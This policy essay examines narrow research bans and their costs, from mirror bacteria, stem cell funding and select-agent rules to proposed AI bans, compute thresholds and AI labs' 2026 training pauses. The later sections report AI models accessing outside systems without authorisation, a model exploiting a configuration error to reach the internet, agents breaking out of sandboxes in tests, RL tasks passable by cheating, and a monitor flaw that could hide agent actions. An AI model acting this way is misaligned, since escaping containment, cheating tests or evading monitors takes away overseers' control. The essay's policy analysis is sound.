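A public warning about dangerous research may give someone the idea of pursuing it. Kalra and her colleagues list several reasons someone might want mirror life, including the belief that it could serve as a controllable weapon. They advise the United States to avoid statements that could create mistrust or start a competition, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so.

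They still reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world. The idea was also public already. Scientists had discussed the dangers in *Science* in 1992, and the American grants of 2019 described the aim of building mirror cells. Before the warning, a reader could have found the goal without learning why it might be disastrous.

Keeping quiet about a danger can also do harm. Western governments' silence about Novichok nerve agents helped keep them off the inspectors' lists until after the Salisbury poisoning. The warning about mirror life probably attracted some attention, but at the time a newly interested group would still have needed many years and a great deal of money to create it.

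### What makes an early ban easier or harder?

Nobody sells mirror bacteria, no patient depends on them and no scientist has built a career on a working one. Few laboratories have the skills to help make them, and several of those laboratories' leaders signed the warning. Virologists, by contrast, already have grants, laboratories and altered viruses to defend. Researchers at the 2025 Asilomar meeting supported a statement on mirror life but could not agree about research on dangerous pathogens, according to Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology.

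The expected benefits of making mirror bacteria are also unusually small. Influenza researchers could argue that they had to make a dangerous virus to learn how to recognise one in nature. That argument is weaker for mirror bacteria because nobody expects to find them in nature, although Zhu has raised the possibility that they exist. Most of their proposed uses have an alternative, so scientists give up little by accepting the ban on the organism.

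An early ban has to be based on a prediction. There is no accident to investigate and no infected animal to study, so a government that doubts the danger can reasonably ask why it should act. According to the National Academies, one speaker at a workshop that the campaigners had requested called it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Rule-makers also have to guess which technical route will succeed. A rule that covers today's obvious precursors could miss the one that matters, while a broader rule could restrict ordinary research on ribosomes or synthetic cells.

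For years, compliance will be little evidence of the ban's strength, because nobody will be able to build a mirror bacterium. The ban will be tested once the parts are cheap and biologists know how to assemble a cell. By then, many of the people who signed the warning may have retired, and the laboratories able to do the work may be in countries that never joined the discussion.

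## What do narrow bans cost the research around them?

Nobody has estimated how many useful drugs a ban on mirror ribosomes would delay, but researchers have tried to measure what some earlier restrictions cost neighbouring science. A restriction can spread to work that it permits in four ways:

1. Shared methods: one procedure can produce both forbidden and harmless results, so a rule that limits the procedure limits both.
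2. Cautious administrators: officials and university managers delay lawful projects or add requirements of their own, because they expect more blame for approving something dangerous than for blocking something useful.
3. Scientists' fear: the chilling effect leads researchers to avoid lawful topics.
4. Loss of trained people: specialists leave the field and take skills that the permitted research also needs.

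The evidence comes mostly from the United States, and none of it concerns an outright ban on one type of experiment. The closest cases are a limit on federal money for stem cell research, a licensing system for dangerous pathogens, and a political attack on grants that the government never withdrew.

### Stem cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants to pay for research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells, but not for making or studying new ones. Researchers could still use private or state money to do either.

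Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by tracing the papers that cited 16 important publications on embryonic stem cells. They sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad. They then did the same for 51 publications on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only one of them, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two. In simplified form, the calculation was:

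effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth, for stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth, for RNA interference)

If American citations to the stem cell papers tripled and foreign ones grew sixfold, while both tripled for RNA interference, the result would be 0.5, meaning American stem cell research was at half the expected level. The real calculation also adjusted for each paper's age and how often scientists normally cited it.

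Furman and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other groups of papers. The table shows how far American research on embryonic stem cells was from the expected level in each case.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% below | 59% below | 29% below |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% below | 46% below | 23% below |
| Adult and animal stem cells | 28% below (uncertain) | 36% below | 5% above (uncertain) |

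Compared with RNA interference research, American output was lowest in 2003 and then recovered. By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The policy itself was probably not the only cause of the gap. The gap was already large in 2001, but Bush didn't announce the policy until August of that year, and a project takes at least six months to produce a paper. His administration had put stem cell grant applications on hold earlier that year, so uncertainty probably contributed. There may also have been a gap in 1999, before he took office, though it had mostly closed by 2000.

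The comparison with adult and animal stem cells is harder to interpret. It shows a smaller American shortfall in embryonic research than the main comparison does. Furman and colleagues considered it unreliable because scientists could easily move between the different kinds of stem cell. But if Americans had moved from embryonic cells to the others, American output on those would have risen and the shortfall would look larger. Perhaps American scientists were losing ground in all stem cell research for unrelated reasons. Or the policy may have discouraged work on adult and animal cells even though it did not restrict that work, in which case the main comparison misses part of the cost.

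The method also cannot separate research on new cell lines from research on the old ones, which the government was willing to fund. Some of the decline must have been in work the policy was meant to prevent. But laboratories that used both kinds of line needed separate premises and equipment for the work that federal money could not support. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other things, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

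### Who recovered?

Wealthy universities coped best. On average, output fell by about 33 per cent at the top 25 American universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost fully after 2003, while the others recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues also did well. Their joint papers fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

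A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall loss. It covered 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research.

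The two results are compatible. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the 1998 discovery, so an early dip hardly affects the total for the whole period. Vakili and colleagues also noticed an initial lag in the United States. Their comparison assumes that Americans would otherwise have had about the same share in each field, but Americans might have had a larger share in a field they had started.

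The loss was clearer in the work the policy targeted. Moon and Cho, cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that the American share of papers on making new cell lines fell by about 6 per cent relative to other embryonic stem cell research. Such papers made up less than a tenth of the field.

Outright prohibitions seem to have had a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries with strict rules or strong cultural opposition, including Germany, Italy and Japan. These countries contributed to 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. They kept their position in the permitted fields, which suggests a country can suppress one kind of stem cell research without visibly damaging the rest. However, the countries that restricted the work may also have been less interested in it to begin with.

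### The price of an anthrax paper

A restriction can make research more expensive without making the field smaller. American laboratories have had to follow rules for transferring dangerous pathogens since the 1990s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, after the anthrax letters of 2001 Congress added a licensing system for listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and barred certain people from working with them, including those with criminal records and visitors from designated countries.

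*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) used published papers to look for damage to anthrax and Ebola research. By most measures, the two fields grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers each year, more newcomers entered the fields, and more institutions worked together.

But authors also entered and left the field faster than before. Dias and colleagues saw no such change in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover, so the rules may have driven some experienced people away. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, even though that work was relatively safe.

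The largest change was in cost. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002, but only three afterwards. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. Dias and colleagues put the increase for the two pathogens at roughly two- to fivefold.

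The rules are not solely to blame, because the government greatly increased its spending on these pathogens at the same time, as Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80 per cent even if no rules change. New money may also pay for buildings and training that take years to produce results. A fair test would need another field that received a similar increase in funding without the new rules. *Klebsiella* is a reasonable comparison for author turnover, but it did not attract the same sudden interest.

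Government agencies that worked with select agents, including the Department of Defense, added to the burden by introducing security programmes stricter than the law required, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. The extra security may not have been excessive, since the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army laboratory.

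The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the rules might also hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack, according to *Pathogen Security*. The number of papers has grown, which is some evidence against this, but the growth does not show whether vaccines and treatments arrived sooner or later than they would have without the rules.

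### Self-censorship

Scientists had reason to be nervous about the new terror laws. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines and ended up with a record that could have ruined his hopes of a military career, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. A case like this can frighten researchers who have done nothing wrong, but those who quietly choose another topic because of it don't appear in court records.

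For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), the sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues interviewed 41 American researchers about work that they or others had avoided. Informal pressures often mattered more than formal rules. For example, some scientists stopped using certain animals because they feared animal rights activists.

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied a dispute in which no researcher lost funding. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House rejected his proposal by two votes. That October a congressional employee mistakenly sent the NIH a conservative Christian group's list of more than 250 other grants, most of them for research on sex, drug use or HIV. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all.

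Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half of these had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from later grant applications. About 17 per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7 per cent had reframed their work to make it less controversial. Four people said they had changed jobs because of the dispute, including one who left academic research and another who left the country. About a tenth felt proud to be on the list, and some of them became more determined to finish their work.

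These figures depend on people's memories and their own explanations for what they did. Kempner had no comparison group of scientists outside the list, and some researchers would have changed topics anyway. The people who replied may also have been unusually angry, although three scientists refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Even if everyone who did not reply had carried on as before, about 12 per cent of those on the list would still have changed or dropped a study.

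Removing a word from a grant application does less harm to research than abandoning a project, but it can undermine oversight. Kempner could not check whether funding for sex research had fallen, because scientists had removed the terms she would have searched for. The same could happen with dangerous biology. In 2025 NIH officials searched the agency's grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, and applicants who expect another search have a reason to describe their experiments in less alarming terms.

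The scientists said that here too, NIH officials often advised them to remove controversial words, and one researcher thought the advice sometimes amounted to proposing a different project.

### Experiments that can go either way

Fear and caution depend partly on how officials run a ban, but the overlap in methods between banned and permitted research is harder to avoid because it comes from the science itself. In virology and bacteriology, the experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous use the same techniques as *loss-of-function* research, which weakens a pathogen and often leads to vaccines.

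*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), by Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured the overlap. The team trained software to find papers in which scientists had altered a pathogen's ability to cause disease, and it identified about 7,000 published between 2000 and mid-2022. Specialists then read a sample of 488.

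About 29 per cent of the papers reported both gains and losses of function. Judging from the study's other percentages, roughly 25 per cent reported only gains and 46 per cent only losses, which would mean that more than half of the papers with a gain also reported a loss. In one study, scientists altered a fungus to learn how it resists drugs. Some of the new strains could not grow in mice, while others grew faster than the original.

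A ban on one technique would be a poor way to stop the dangerous work. Serial passage, in which scientists pass a pathogen from one animal or cell culture to the next, appeared in 42 per cent of the papers that reported only gains of function and 10 per cent of those that reported only losses. Banning it would have caught roughly 320 papers about weakened pathogens and missed about 1,000 that reported only gains.

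A rule about outcomes still depends on predicting them, and a researcher may delete a gene because nobody knows what it does. Schuerger and colleagues conclude that restricting gain-of-function research would also restrict less risky work and might delay improvements in public health. About 24 per cent of the papers they reviewed concerned vaccine development, as did 35 per cent of those that reported only losses of function.

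A narrow ban could eliminate much less than 29 per cent of this research, because Schuerger and colleagues included every kind of pathogen and counted changes as mild as adapting a human virus to infect mice. Only 2 per cent of the papers involved infecting ferrets, so a ban on making bird flu spread between ferrets would have affected a tiny part of the field. The true proportions may differ, since the software searched only papers in English and could not find unpublished industrial research.

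How much a narrow ban disrupts nearby research depends mainly on how officials define what is banned. A definition limited to pathogens that could cause a pandemic would probably have spared most of the tuberculosis projects that the NIH suspended in 2025.

### Benefits and substitutes

Studies of publications can miss the main benefit of a restriction. If the select agent rules prevented a theft of anthrax, no paper records it. Preventing one attack might justify years of expensive research, but nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. Supporters of the stem cell policy wanted a different benefit, which was to avoid encouraging the destruction of embryos, and counting papers cannot show how much that was worth.

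Publication counts can also exaggerate the loss, because scientists who give up one project usually start another. Furman and colleagues, for example, could not follow scientists who moved into an unrelated field. If a virologist drops a risky influenza experiment and develops a vaccine instead, society loses only the difference in value between the two projects, and it gains if the vaccine is worth more.

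Restrictions sometimes encourage scientists to find a substitute. Shinya Yamanaka developed his method of making stem cells without embryos in Japan, which Vakili and colleagues classed as restrictive. The limits may have made the search for such a method more attractive, but that is a guess, and scientists had strong medical reasons to want one anyway.

Other funders can replace money that a government withholds. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the 2001 policy had increased total funding by provoking state governments, companies and donors to step in. American states provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the federal government had spent about $24 million on it in 2005. Much of the state money was slow to reach laboratories, and it went to a few places. California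 alone accounted for 30 per cent of American papers in the field. The states and donors could otherwise have spent their money on other research.

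## Could one part of AI research be banned while the rest continues?

Several groups have proposed giving up one part of AI research and keeping the rest. This is difficult because different parts of the research share methods, as in virology, where the same experiment can strengthen or weaken a pathogen. The leading AI companies build general-purpose models, so a single model may write software, summarise medical papers and help design its replacement.

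A developer makes such a model in stages, and a ban could apply to any of them:

1. **Pretraining.** The developer runs a huge body of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. This is usually the most expensive stage.
2. **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, and software rewards it for success.
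3. **Inference.** Customers or the company's own staff run the finished model.

A rule could also restrict the data, the chips or the *algorithms*, meaning the methods of training.

### What the proposals would restrict

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it (AI Safety Newsletter). An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey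 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). More than 65,000 people eventually signed (the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*).

The statement bans a result but doesn't specify which steps towards it are allowed or who decides when scientists agree. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing similarly made heritable editing depend on broad agreement in society without naming anyone to judge when that had been reached.

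The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. The coalition would also restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This covers four kinds of work:

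- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods of training a model across scattered sites, beyond the reach of inspectors;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited work.

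In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about automated AI development. Many of them feared *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a halt.

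Some biosecurity researchers would restrict the data used to train AI models. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and on measurements of what their mutations do, might help someone design a worse virus. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, voluntarily excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which exempts purely computational work, would not have required this.

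In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness". He feared that conscious machines might suffer and that people might create them in enormous numbers.

The table compares the five areas by how much the restricted work overlaps with other work, what an inspector could see, and what might weaken the rule over time.

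| Restricted area | Overlap with other work | What an inspector could see | What might weaken the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Most steps towards it also improve ordinary products | Little until someone tests a finished system | Disputes over which systems qualify |
| Better training algorithms | Almost every AI developer can use them | Publications and staff, but not private ideas | Secret progress, or a new kind of AI |
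| AI that develops its successors | The same models, programmers and chips do ordinary software work | Company records of what each model did | A gradual rise in the share of work that models do |
| Dangerous pathogen data | Vaccine designers and disease trackers need some of the same data | Lists of training data | Private copies, and further training of published models |
| Systems that might suffer | Unknown, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness | Researchers' stated aims | Ordinary models that come to resemble conscious beings |

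The pathogen rule is the easiest to separate from other work. A developer can delete certain files and still train a useful model on the rest, and a regulator could keep a list of restricted data, as the chemical weapons inspectors do for chemicals. But many viral genomes are already public, and anyone with a published model's weights can train it further. Researchers did this to Evo 2, using sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and recovered part of the missing ability. A restriction would probably work better for new, unreleased laboratory measurements.

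The word "knowingly" creates a different weakness in Metzinger's proposal. A company that investigates whether its models can suffer may learn something that brings its work under the moratorium, while one that never investigates can keep claiming ignorance. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, but scientists would first have to agree on which tests to use.

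### Europe bans uses instead

A ban is much simpler when it applies to a use of AI, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited selling or using AI for certain practices. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and authorities may not use it to score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

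The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and it generally lets developers experiment before they put a product on the market. A university laboratory may therefore build software that reads emotions from faces, but a call centre may not install it to watch its staff, and employees can complain if it does.

Amendments that took effect on 2 December 2026 also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans are closer to restricting what a system can do. An ordinary image generator may be able to make such images even if its developer never intended it to, so the developer may have to add safeguards before selling it. Research is still exempt from the bans, but researchers remain subject to criminal law on child abuse material.

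A ban on uses of AI cannot address a danger that arises before the product is sold, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training. The proposals on superintelligence and self-improvement therefore have to restrict development, where it is much harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

### Separating the forbidden work

AI already does a large share of the routine work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, according to Scientific American.

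An engineer may use Claude to repair a billing page and then to speed up a training program. The model and the chips are the same, so a ban on AI that builds its successors has to distinguish between tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes AI that assists human developers from full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part, but there are many stages between the two. A model that writes 80 per cent of the code while people choose the goals is still an assistant. Nobody has identified the share of the work, or the amount of human supervision, at which it stops being one.

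The draft treaty has a similar difficulty with algorithms, because a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model would help a hospital as well as a company trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would therefore protect research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, so long as it did not advance general abilities. They hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

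That seems right, and the cost may be even higher. The draft would also stop governments from assisting prohibited research by funding, teaching or publishing it. A university lecturer would have to know which recent training methods she could explain to students. Many computer scientists would probably avoid the whole subject, as some American researchers avoided controversial topics after politicians attacked their grants.

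Scher and colleagues propose several measures that would help. Researchers could ask the international office whether a project was restricted, which would work like an advance ruling. The office could revise its categories as the field changed. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors could check that developers used only methods on an approved list, so developers who kept to those methods would have little to fear. People could also keep using existing models, which would preserve much of AI's present value.

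Safety research is harder to protect. Amodei would exempt it from limits on self-improvement, and any sensible ban would try to do the same. But researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made the models far better products. A company could describe much of its ordinary research as work to make models more reliable. An outside reviewer could reject the weakest claims but would often face work that served both safety and commercial purposes.

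### What an inspector could check

Large training runs are much easier to find than new ideas. A company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

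The draft treaty would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then check how people used the chips:

1. The operator declares which jobs the chips are running.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the building's power use, heat and network traffic.
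3. They may rerun some jobs to confirm that the operator described them correctly.
4. They may also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so slow cables would let the chips serve customers but not train a large model.

Scher and colleagues think existing security technology has too many flaws for inspectors to rely on remote monitoring. Inspectors would need to visit the chips in person or have the owner switch them off. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought.

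An algorithm may exist only in a notebook or a few hundred lines of code, so inspectors looking for forbidden research would mainly have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

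This could work reasonably well while progress depends on large teams. It would work badly against a small group looking for a different approach to AI, which might need only ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. American controls on encryption, which the draft's commentary cites as a precedent, are a warning. Until 1996 the government controlled much cryptographic technology as if it were a weapon, but strong encryption still spread around the world.

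Another weakness is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had approved the inspection by consensus, and the council would start with those two countries as its only members. Both would still run their own intelligence operations, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious. But members of the chemical weapons treaty have been reluctant to demand such inspections even though the accused country cannot block them.

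The surveillance of researchers also worries people who fear authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would concentrate far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This reply works only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. If it is distant, citizens would accept the surveillance for little benefit.

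### Computing power as a substitute for danger

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so rule-makers look for something they can count in advance. The usual choice is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetical operations that the chips perform during training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, a developer can estimate it before starting:

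training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a legal limit on compute as part of a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The draft treaty from MIRI's team is much stricter. It would not restrict training below 10²² FLOP, but would require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ and prohibit anything larger. The example above would be legal with approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit training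 a similar model in the same way.

Such a limit loses its force as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, developers would need only 1/3ᵗ of the original amount:

| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model of today | What a 10²⁴ run could match, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
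| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

The treaty's upper threshold is 100 times its lower one. At this rate, algorithms would become 100 times more efficient in about 4.2 years. Anyone could then match the capability of today's models trained with 10²⁴ operations while staying under the lower threshold, without asking permission.

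The same progress would undermine the limit on unmonitored chips. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than three months.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it work longer on each problem, and a limit on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

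A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues don't want that and doubt anyone could do it, so they would also restrict research on algorithms. Inspectors can check compute fairly well, but the limit on it would last only as long as the research ban, which they can check much less well.

The best defence of the research ban is that it doesn't have to be perfect. Most researchers want legal jobs and recognition, so governments could slow the field considerably by ending its funding and publication. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of 3, a hundredfold improvement would take more than 11 years instead of about four. Gradual improvement would also give officials time to lower the thresholds, though a sudden breakthrough in secret would not.

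### Limits on what a model can do

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed letting a qualified public agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without comparable improvements in safety. He did not propose specific thresholds.

More efficient algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would be over it whether its developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²³. Small models that couldn't do anything dangerous would stay legal, and so would large ones with good safeguards.

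The disadvantage is that developers have to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so the law has to stop them earlier. A model that recognised a test might also hide its abilities. Combining the two kinds of threshold would solve part of the problem. A regulator could require tests at fixed points in any training run above a compute threshold, and stop the run if the model failed. Smaller runs would still go untested, and the regulator would need to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

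Either kind of limit could fail if only some countries adopted it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies. A company that stops has to trust that its rivals will not use the time to overtake it.

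### The laboratories' partial halts

AI companies stopped some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after several of their models accessed outside computer systems without authorisation during tests or training.

| Company | What it halted | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Summer; it gave no exact dates | Both had resumed by 31 August |
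| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained closed |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | After the two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | The August announcement gave no date |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | From about 20 September | 1 October |

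Anthropic could halt part of its training because it had already divided the work into separate environments. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it used the halt to build software that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar program now monitors the higher-risk training environments. In late August, some environments were still closed because staff had to review them by hand, and others because they needed a better version of the software.

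The company had made another partial halt in April, when it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Such work also proved hard to classify reliably. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

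OpenAI's August halt covered more than the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. Many jobs involving Astra, its most capable new model, were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

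In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

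These episodes are good evidence that a company can identify one kind of AI work, stop it and keep the rest going. Its own engineers can see every job on its computers, far more than a foreign inspector could. The pauses were also useful because staff found and repaired serious faults.

The companies' pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a ban would last. No company had to give up a product permanently, and a rival could gain only a small lead in two weeks. Each company wrote its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. The 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments was also temporary, but it lasted seven months and covered scientists at many institutions.

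Outsiders also had to take much of this on trust. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

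### The 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a longer halt. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's *alignment* (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

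A six-week pause in pretraining is a substantial delay by industry standards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

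But the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Algorithms can therefore improve while the large chips are idle. If they improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, six weeks of progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by about 12 per cent.

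Anthropic also adopted a limited ban on self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", though the model may do other work. Because the rule applies to a particular model for a fixed period, nobody has to decide how much human involvement makes AI research acceptable. Somebody still has to decide which projects count as capability research, but the company's records should show what the model worked on, and an outside evaluator with access to those records could check them. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

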